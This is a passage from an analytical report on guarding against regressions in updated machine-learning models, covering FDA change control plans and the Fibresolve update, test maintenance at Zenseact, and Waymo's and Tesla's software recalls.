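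The comparisons also often reuse one test set, and developers learn a little about it at each release. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, limit this by telling developers only whether the candidate passed. Even then, ten successive tests can lead to 1,023 hypotheses, because what the developers propose next depends on the earlier verdicts. Dividing a 5% error rate equally among these would leave about 0.005% for each, which is too strict for most medical test sets. Their method instead passes the error allowance of an approved update on to later tests, and accounts for the similar errors that successive versions of a model tend to make. In their experiments, it approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods while controlling the rate of bad approvals.

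*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) gives another way to bound total drift. Developers declare in advance which inputs an update may affect, then measure how often the model's decisions change on all other inputs. Total drift outside the declared areas is at most the sum of these rates across updates. If each update changes 1% of decisions on those other inputs, the bound is 10% after ten updates and 100% after 100, when it is no longer informative. The rates include both good and bad changes, so they show where to look for losses but not whether there are any.

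In practice, acceptance rules increasingly include a fixed point of comparison. RAPS (2024) reported that FDA guidance has some manufacturers compare a new device with the version cleared before any pre-approved changes. An update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, had to meet the original device's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, it also had to be non-inferior to the prior version in patient subgroups. The overall targets are fixed, but if later updates used the same rule, performance in a subgroup could still decline slightly with each update.

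To close that gap, a team can apply the fixed comparison to each critical slice. For pedestrians at night in rain, it could require that recall stay within 5 points of both the latest version and the best one released so far. It should run all these versions on the same new cases, because the best past score was probably partly luck. For int8 models, the team also has to keep the old compiler and a working old chip, or it won't be able to reproduce the earlier version for comparison.

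## Medical imaging: updates under a change plan approved in advance

In the United States, a maker of medical imaging software can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve the tests an updated model must pass before release, even before building that model. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the maker describes the updates it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorizes the plan together with the device, the maker may release updates that follow the plan without a new submission.

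Most imaging AI reaches the US market through a *510(k)*, a submission in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Without an approved change plan, the maker must submit a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Congress created the exception for planned changes in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain. The agency reissued this guidance on August 18, 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). Plans are optional, as agency staff stressed in the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025).

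### The contents of a plan

A plan has three parts. The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the maker intends. The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.

The FDA illustrates the limits of these plans with a hypothetical product that flags chest X-rays showing a misplaced feeding tube. Its plan allows the maker to retrain the network for higher sensitivity and to support more X-ray machines. The maker then retrains the model on the same images to recognize pneumothorax as well, and finds that sensitivity and specificity are as good as for feeding tubes. The maker still needs a new submission because the plan did not include pneumothorax. Selling a device that departs from its plan can be illegal,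 and the FDA can seize the device.

### The tests that the FDA recommends

The guidance is not binding, and much of its advice on testing is a list of questions for the maker to answer. The December 2024 text covers most of the precautions described in earlier sections, but leaves the details to the maker:

| Recommended precaution | Loss it can reveal or prevent | Left to the maker |
|---|---|---|
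| Compare the update with both the original device and the last modified version | Gradual decline across updates | The largest tolerable loss |
| Keep test data away from the developers | A false gain from training on test cases | How often to reuse the test set |
| Evaluate high-risk subgroups | A loss that the average hides | Which subgroups, and whether each must pass |
| Include known challenging cases | A loss on difficult images | Which cases, and how many |
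| Check that a gain in sensitivity does not cost too much specificity, or the reverse | A shifted operating point | How much is too much |

The FDA also asks how the maker will choose the sample size, how it will notice changes in patient subgroups after release, and whether it has criteria for going back to the previous version.

The guidance sets no numerical margins. In one hypothetical example, for software that warns of a patient's sudden decline, any loss of sensitivity must stay within "a pre-specified non-inferiority margin of z%". A footnote says that a real plan should have specific criteria whenever possible. The agency judges each plan by the benefits and risks of the device, so it could accept a margin of 2 points for one product and 10 for another.

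The advice on subgroups is also open-ended. The agency most often names race, ethnicity, disease severity, sex and age, and it also mentions disease subtypes and scanning protocols. A maker could therefore test a pneumothorax classifier by age and sex but not by whether the patient has a chest drain. Subgroup discovery could expose the omission, but the agency doesn't ask for it in the guidance.

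If an update fails its criteria, the maker should record the failure and not release the update. An exception lets the maker test again if the cause of the failure lies outside the plan. A regulatory specialist in *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) reads this to mean that only an "unresolvable" failure blocks a release. Retesting is reasonable if, for example, a batch of scans was corrupted. But a team that looks for an outside cause after every failure gives bad updates extra chances to pass. An update whose true loss equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing one non-inferiority test at the 5% level, and about a 10% chance of passing at least one of two tests on separate data.

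### Whether an int8 conversion needs a submission

Change plans are optional, so a manufacturer doesn't need one for an int8 conversion. The December 2024 guidance doesn't mention quantization, so whether the conversion requires a new submission depends on the general rule about safety and effectiveness. A 510(k) device needs a new submission if the conversion could *significantly* affect either one. For higher-risk devices that went through full premarket approval, any effect on safety or effectiveness requires a new submission, with some exceptions.

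The maker first decides whether the change is minor, and if it decides that it is, it only has to document the conversion in its own quality system. A medical conversion as mild as the plant disease classifier's might count as minor, while one that lost as much recall as the road-user detector's clearly would not. A loss confined to a rare finding is harder to judge, because a maker that looks only at the average would conclude that the change needs no outside review. The maker should therefore count the flips for each finding and subgroup before deciding.

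A maker can also include the int8 conversion in its change plan. The FDA gives two hypothetical examples that come close. In one, the maker of a skin-lesion analyser extends it to new smartphones, provided that performance stays statistically equivalent to the baseline. In the other, the maker of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers may speed up detection if sensitivity and specificity stay above preset levels, and it increases the speed by 20%. An int8 conversion could follow the same pattern, but the plan would have to list it, since permission to retrain on new data doesn't obviously cover a change of number format. The limits in the second example apply to overall performance, with no separate limit for small lesions.

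### Fibresolve's plan and its first update

Fibresolve, made by the California company IMVARIA, is one of the few devices for which both the change plan and an update made under it are public. It analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), which is lung scarring with no known cause. Version 1 received authorization in 2024.

IMVARIA submitted its change plan on June 30, 2025. The FDA (2025) cleared it on November 7 and published a summary with the decision. The plan allows three kinds of change: a different model architecture, new training data, and additional inputs alongside the scan. An update must have "at minimum, non-inferior absolute performance", but the summary does not quantify this. For a change of architecture, it mentions a comparison with the prior version and the statistical standards of the original clearance, but does not name any patient subgroups.

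The margin became public in July 2026, when *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, a paper by IMVARIA staff and outside colleagues, reported the results for version 2. The paper describes the plan as part of the device's original authorization, but the agency's records show that the plan came with the 2025 clearance. Version 2 combines version 1's output with that of a second network, which uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the volume of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If any of this extra information is missing, the software uses version 1 alone.

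The developers trained the new network on the patients used to develop version 1, none of whom were in the test set. They then ran both versions on the 300 patients from the original validation study. The plan required them to rule out a loss of 10 points in sensitivity or specificity:

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (83 patients with IPF) | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) | +3.6 | −1.2 to +9.1 |
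| Specificity (217 without IPF) | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) | +1.4 | −0.5 to +3.7 |

Both intervals are well clear of −10, so version 2 passed. It would also have passed with a 5-point margin.

The versions disagreed on 10 of the 300 patients. The totals and intervals together imply that version 2 corrected four misses and four false alarms but introduced one miss and one false alarm. The paper reports a McNemar p-value of 1.00, which seems to come from comparing how many patients each version flagged (63 each) instead of how many it got right. With eight corrections and two new errors, the exact test gives p = 0.11. That is still weak evidence of an improvement, but this gate required only evidence against a large loss.

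### How demanding Fibresolve's test was

The paired design is sound, and the result makes a large overall loss unlikely, but the criteria are lenient. A 10-point margin allows sensitivity to fall from 41% to just above 31%, which would mean losing almost a quarter of the patients whom version 1 identifies.

IMVARIA based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance, so the tolerated loss depends on the size of the original study. With a quarter as many patients, the lower end for sensitivity would have been about 18 points below the measured value, and the same method would have allowed an 18-point margin. The margin should instead reflect how many extra missed diagnoses doctors and patients can accept, regardless of the study's size.

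The protocol also called for non-inferiority in subgroups, but *Paired Validation* describes its subgroup results as exploratory and useful only for finding gross inconsistencies. The test set is too small to support much more. Ruling out a 10-point fall in sensitivity takes at least 29 patients with IPF, even if no result flips, and the set has only about 23 patients scanned on Philips machines, with or without IPF. Both versions had a sensitivity of 11.8% among patients whose lung function was still good, so a 10-point margin in that group would allow an update that detects almost nobody with early disease.

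The FDA had pointed out other weaknesses in the test set when it authorized version 1. In its *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, reviewers warned that the scans dated from 2005 to 2018 and might not represent modern equipment, so they required a postmarket study on modern scans. They also rejected the original endpoints as statistically unsound, because the study compared the device's sensitivity with that of a panel of doctors but its specificity with a fixed figure of 80%, a combination that favoured the device. The FDA still authorized the device for a "small probable benefit" in a disease that is hard to diagnose.

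Version 2 had to meet the same overall endpoints on the same set of old scans. Of those 300 scans, 163 also had slices thicker than the 3 mm the device's label allows, and the formal non-inferiority test included them. On the 137 scans within the label, sensitivity rose from 55.0% to 57.5%, or one more patient detected out of 40. Specificity rose from 82.5% to 84.5%, but the lower bound of its interval was 76.0%, so the results on these scans don't show that it exceeds 80%.

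Federal rules for this type of device require enough test cases from important subgroups, including early disease, to estimate performance in each. They don't set a minimum score for any subgroup or limit how far a subgroup's score may drop after an update.

### How many devices have plans

Few makers use the scheme. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues examined AI devices that the agency authorized from 2023 to 2025 (*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, 2026). Of 794 devices, 43 (5.4%) had a plan (Eglovitch, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, 2026). Of those with plans, 90% publicly listed the permitted modifications, 83% reported a protocol, and 72% covered all four elements the researchers looked for.

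A review of radiology alone, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* (2026), found 34 devices with plans among the 870 on the agency's list up to April 2026. Twenty-two of the 34 received clearance in 2025, so use is growing. The reviewers scored each public summary out of 8 for completeness, and the scores ranged from 0 to 8 with a mean of 5. None of the summaries described continuous performance monitoring or how much drift would trigger retraining.

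The counts are hard to reconcile with an earlier one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reported plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorized in 2024. If Dabek and colleagues' total of 43 is right, that leaves 15 for 2023 and 2025 combined, but the radiology review found 22 in 2025 alone. Poor records may explain part of the discrepancy, since the agency's database and its individual summaries did not match for 9 of the 34 radiology devices. Even on the highest count, about five in six devices had no plan.

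These completeness scores are also a poor measure of how strict the plans are. Fibresolve's summary lists modifications and test methods, which would raise its score in such a review, but a hospital could not learn from it that the margin was 10 points.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force in August 2024, takes a similar approach. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) explain in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* that makers can update a model without renewed approval if they have clearly described how they collect data and retrain, and if they monitor quality in real use. However, the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems don't apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on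 AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). Until then, makers depend mainly on the EU's general rules for medical devices, which require a new assessment for significant changes to a certified device.

In 2023, the UK, US and Canadian medical device regulators jointly published five guiding principles for change plans. Such principles encourage makers to plan and test updates carefully, but unlike the US statute, they don't exempt an update from review.

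### Flexible criteria and public criteria

Makers argue that updates should reach patients quickly and that a new clinical study for each one is wasteful. *Paired Validation* claims that improvements could previously take years to reach an authorized product, and that comparing versions on a fixed set of known cases is far more efficient. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, from a surgeons' society, similarly warns that without good plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay useful improvements. The agency cleared Fibresolve's plan in a little over four months, so running studies and preparing submissions would presumably take up most of those years. Comparing versions this way does reduce time and work, but much of the reduction comes from reusing the old test set, which is the weakest part of the evidence.

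The argument for flexibility in the criteria themselves is stronger. Medical knowledge changes, and a rigid plan can tie a manufacturer to an outdated test. Doctors revised the guidelines for diagnosing IPF in 2022, after the Fibresolve test data were complete. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer of ventilator software needs a new submission because it has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, even though the plan allowed the update itself. Margins should also differ between diseases, because some missed findings are far more urgent than others.

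All of this can be made public. The radiology reviewers want standardized public reporting of monitoring and retraining triggers as a condition of authorizing any plan. The agency already recommends that public summaries include the performance requirements an update must meet, though makers may leave out trade secrets. IMVARIA published its 10-point margin while keeping the details of its network proprietary, which suggests that a margin need not be a trade secret.

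When a maker publishes a margin only alongside the results, outsiders have to trust that the maker chose it beforehand. If the summary of the plan gave the margin and number of cases for each critical subgroup, a hospital could judge the gate before the first update arrived. It could also see which subgroups had too few cases to test, and check the new version on its own patients from those groups before relying on it.

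## Driving: tests before release and a regression found on the road

US makers of driving software can release an update without federal review, and they don't need a regulator to approve the update or the tests it must pass. The developer decides when the update is ready, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can act afterwards if the vehicles prove defective. Protection against a regression therefore depends mostly on the developer's own tests and on how quickly it notices a fault on the road.

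### From recorded drives to the whole fleet

Testing usually starts with *replay*, in which the team runs the candidate on stored sensor data from past drives and compares its output with the reference's. Replay uses real rain and headlights, and the team can repeat it for every version. But the recording shows only what the cameras saw along the path the old software drove. If the candidate would have moved off two seconds earlier, the rest of the recording no longer matches where the car would be. Replay is therefore better for comparing detections than for comparing driving.

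In *simulation*, the scene changes with the car's actions, so a team can test the detector, the prediction of other road users' movements and the planner together. As with artificial fog, how far the results can be trusted depends on how closely the simulation resembles real roads.

A third method is *silent running*, or shadow mode. The candidate runs in cars on the road and receives the same sensor data as the reference, but only the reference controls the car. The software saves the moments when the two disagree. Suppose a fleet passes 1,000 pedestrians at night in rain each week, and the models differ as they did in the running example. Engineers would have about 250 disagreements to review each week, including 200 negative flips. That is five times as many as the frozen test set contains. The method doesn't reveal pedestrians that both models miss, and it can't show what would have happened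 if the candidate had been driving. It also needs enough computing power to run both models, which a chip chosen for int8 may lack.

Finally, in a *staged deployment*, the developer installs the candidate in a few cars and adds more if nothing goes wrong. If something goes wrong, a *rollback* restores the previous version. Staging limits how many people a bad update can harm, but a few cars encounter few rare situations.

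### Tests rewritten after retraining

At Zenseact, a Swedish company that develops autonomous driving software, tests often needed changes after a network was retrained. Berglund, Grube and colleagues (2023), in *Test Maintenance for Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed nine employees from five teams there and studied the history of several tests. They found that results could differ after retraining, or between graphics chips, even when nobody had edited the test or the surrounding code. After each failure, the teams had to work out whether the new network had a fault or the test was too strict.

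A typical test expects the car to intervene, for example by braking, at a certain moment in a scene. A retrained network may recognize the obstacle slightly later, and the test then fails even if the car still stops safely. Berglund and colleagues recommend accepting a range, such as 200 milliseconds either side of the expected time. The histories of six tests show how often the teams adjusted such tolerances:

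| What the test checked | Age (months) | Updates | Updates that changed the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of interventions (first test) | 9 | 14 | 13 |
| Number of interventions (second test) | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Number of interventions (third test) | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Time of the first intervention | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| Braking distance, against GPS measurements | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether the car intervened at all | 11 | 10 | No tolerance |

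Of the 35 updates to the five tests that had a tolerance, 28 changed the tolerance. Berglund and colleagues favour the braking-distance test, whose limits came from measurements in a car with high-precision GPS. Basing limits on measurements is sensible, but one update in five months is not a much lower rate than four in fifteen months. They also describe the last test in the table as rarely updated, although they counted ten updates to it.

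Frequently adjusting the tests is risky because the release gate can end up accepting whatever the latest network does. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres during a delay of 200 milliseconds. If it would otherwise have stopped just short of a pedestrian while braking at 6 m/s², it now hits the person at about 21 km/h. Widening the tolerance by another 200 milliseconds after a later retraining allows the same slow decline as measuring the margin only from the previous version. Berglund and colleagues advise keeping tests strict even if they then need more upkeep.

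Zenseact's teams sometimes replaced the network's output with fixed or recorded values to test the braking code alone. This makes the results repeatable, but the test can't detect a regression in the network because the network doesn't run.

In an internal discussion, one participant wanted statistical measures instead of fixed thresholds. The thread also contains a warning that "even if the network statistically improves, it can degrade in one particular sequence". The study concludes that teams need both statistical measures and checks on critical scenes. It covers one company and a few tests, so the frequencies may not apply elsewhere.

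### What the standards require

The main standards set no minimum recall or maximum tolerable loss between versions, so Zenseact couldn't have taken its tolerance from them. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't capable enough, such as a detector missing people in fog. Developers following it set their own acceptance criteria, search for unknown dangerous scenarios and keep watching for new ones after release. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles, including their training data, and calls for a safety argument that stays valid when the model changes.

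UN Regulation No. 156 applies in countries that have adopted it, which the United States has not. It requires manufacturers to have an audited process for software updates and to check whether each update affects a system that the authorities have approved. If it does, the approval may need extending. The car must also be able to return to its previous software, or to a safe state, if an installation fails, but this requirement doesn't cover an update that installs correctly and makes the car drive worse.

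Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, does contain numbers. Under certain conditions, the car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in if

time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds. This is a minimum requirement for the whole car, so a car whose retrained detector recognizes vehicles later than the old one did could still pass, as long as it brakes in time. UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation on automated driving, which relies on a documented safety case, audits and monitoring in use, and sets no required score for individual networks.

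### The Waymo school-bus regression

A regression that reached the road in 2025 is unusually well documented because Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had to explain it to the US government in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Drivers in many US states must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm and wait until the signals end. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for such buses but sometimes drove on too soon.

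| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20 | Waymo issues the software release with the fault |
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet receives it |
| September 22 | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph, then passes a bus with its stop arm out |
| September 25 to November 14 | Police and school authorities issue 12 related citations |
| October | Waymo's engineers notice that such events have increased, and find the cause |
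| October 30 | A safety committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

The fault came from an interaction between two parts of the software. Earlier releases already had a feature that keeps the car from holding up priority vehicles such as buses, and it had not caused the fault before. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and make the car drive on to get out of the way.

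The fault was therefore in prediction and its interaction with planning, so a detector's score would not have shown it. The cars had already begun to yield to the buses when the error occurred, so recall for school buses could have been 100% in both versions, in every slice. A planner-based score such as PKL would not have shown it either, because the car would have moved off even with perfect detection.

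The update might have passed even a test of prediction alone, since the new method could well have been more accurate on average. A simulation of the complete encounter could have caught the fault, with a rule that the car must stay stopped until the bus withdraws its signals. The simulation would have to continue after the car stopped, because a scenario that ended there would have recorded a success.

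A staged rollout can find a fault like this only if the company looks for the behaviour itself and doesn't wait for citations. The 12 citations came over about 50 days, or roughly one every four days across 3,067 cars. If 5% of the fleet had received the release first, Waymo could have expected one citation about every 83 days and, by the rule of three, would have needed about 250 days for a 95% chance of at least one. Events without a citation were probably more common. If there were ten events for every citation, 25 days would have given the same chance of seeing one, and about that long passed between the August release and its wide deployment.

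No collisions resulted, according to the recall report. With the fix, staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo chose this fix over a rollback, which would also have removed the other changes in the August release.

### Incidents after the fix

Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reported that the Austin school district counted five more violations in November, after Waymo wrote in a November 5 letter that updates were in place. These five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because Waymo had only begun to install it by that date and some of the cars may still have had the old software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses.

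Later incidents are harder to dismiss. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the district's total had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, with the latest incident on January 12. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes that incident. An empty Waymo car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other drivers also passed the bus.

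This looks like a different failure from the August regression. The car stopped and requested help, and a remote worker gave the wrong answer. Fully fixing the prediction fault wouldn't have prevented this, and neither would a regression test that left out the remote worker. The investigation is still open, so this reading is provisional.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query* covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will also investigate what caused those later incidents. The query has not yet produced a finding.

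The fact that most of the incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence against it than it sounds, because the period after the fix was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and roughly eight months of school followed before the query. If the rate of incidents had stayed the same, about 80% would have come after the fix. Even if the fix had cut the rate by two-thirds, more than half would have. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA treats the total count as confidential, so the actual rates can't be calculated from public figures.

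Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March. If that is right, the cars went about five school months without one, so the upper bound on the rate is 0.6 citations a month, compared with about seven a month in autumn 2025. That would be a large improvement if the authorities were still issuing citations as readily. But a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation, as happened on September 22, so the lack of citations doesn't establish whether the fix was adequate.

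### Recalls in 2026 that were probably not regressions

Waymo's later recalls also concern rare conditions, but most of the evidence points to abilities that the software never had:

| Recall | Vehicles | Start of affected software | Probable type |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Release of August 20, 2025 | Regression |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | March 2022 | Long-standing gap |
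| Freeway construction zones, July 2026 | 3,871 | March 2022 | Long-standing gap |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | No release publicly identified | Probably the same gap, not fully fixed |

The flooding recall followed one event on April 20, 2026. An empty Waymo car detected water that might be too deep on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, and drove in. Here too, detection worked but the response was wrong. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists affected software going back more than four years and does not identify an update as the origin. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars off faster roads where and when the risk of flooding was high.

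The construction-zone recall does involve perception. On April 11 and 19, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the failures to not recognizing the construction zone and to treating other freeway hazards as more important. The affected software again dates from March 2022, but Waymo had offered public freeway rides only since November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. The weakness was probably old and became dangerous because the cars entered a new setting.

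Waymo updated the software between June 16 and 29, but the problem came back. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that eight closed-lane incidents occurred from October 1 to November 6 and three more on November 9. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the last three came days after another Waymo update intended to reduce such incidents. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. It is still working on a remedy.

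The public accounts don't link the October incidents to a particular release. The incidents may be a regression, if an autumn release undid part of the June fix, but an incomplete fix would explain them just as well.

A non-inferiority test passes a candidate that drives into floods as often as the old version did. Only an absolute requirement, such as a minimum score or a must-pass scene, would block it. Developers would have to review that requirement whenever the cars start to operate somewhere new, even if the software hasn't changed.

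Waymo announced another recall together with the one for closed lanes. It followed a collision in which something blocked a car's view of the police officer whose directions it was obeying, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). No public account links the failure to a particular release. Like losing a pedestrian for several consecutive frames, it would barely lower the model's average recall over separate images.

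### Field monitoring as a detector of rare losses

Field monitoring works best when a fault is frequent and obvious. In October 2021, Tesla released version 10.3 of its "Full Self-Driving" beta, a driver-assistance system that a human driver must supervise. Within about a day, drivers reported false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla returned cars to version 10.2 and sent out a corrected release the next day. It later recalled 11,704 vehicles and reported no crashes.

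The cause was a communication fault between two onboard chips, which led the software to misjudge the speed of other vehicles. Running the network on stored images on a desktop computer would not have revealed the fault. Tesla's drivers noticed it within hours because their cars braked for no reason, but they would not notice that a detector had become worse at finding pedestrians in rain until someone was in danger.

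The school-bus fault lies between these extremes. Waymo's monitoring recorded an event quickly, about a week after the wide deployment. But Waymo recognized only later that this was the first case of a new fault, and the repair was finished 56 days after the event. Few rare conditions have such good outside observers. An Atlanta television station showed a car driving around a school bus in September, and NHTSA opened its first investigation in October in response to a media report, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. In Austin, cameras on the buses themselves record vehicles that pass illegally.

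An increase is also hard to recognize when events are few. Suppose a fleet has two such events in the month before an update and six in the month after, with equal driving in both. If the true rate hadn't changed, a split at least this bad would occur about 14% of the time, by the same coin-toss reasoning as for flips. With two events before and ten after, the probability is 2%. Companies should count encounters as well as events, because a new school term brings more buses and would raise the number of violations even if the software were the same.

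The seven cars that entered closed construction-zone lanes on May 18 ran the same software in the same area, so their failures are correlated, like frames from one clip. They also show how quickly a fleet can repeat a mistake. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day. This was a good response, but it came after the dangerous event.

Monitoring of this kind finds only events, and most missed detections never lead to one. If the detector misses a pedestrian on the pavement and the car passes safely, nobody files a report. Engineers can recover some of these misses from the recordings. When the car first detects a person at 15 metres, software can trace that person back through the earlier frames and count those in which the person was visible but the detector returned no box. The team can then compare the distance of first detection before and after an update, separately for night and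 rain. This method finds late detections, but it finds people the detector missed entirely only if another sensor, such as radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light), picked them up. To find the rest, the team still needs recordings that people have labelled.
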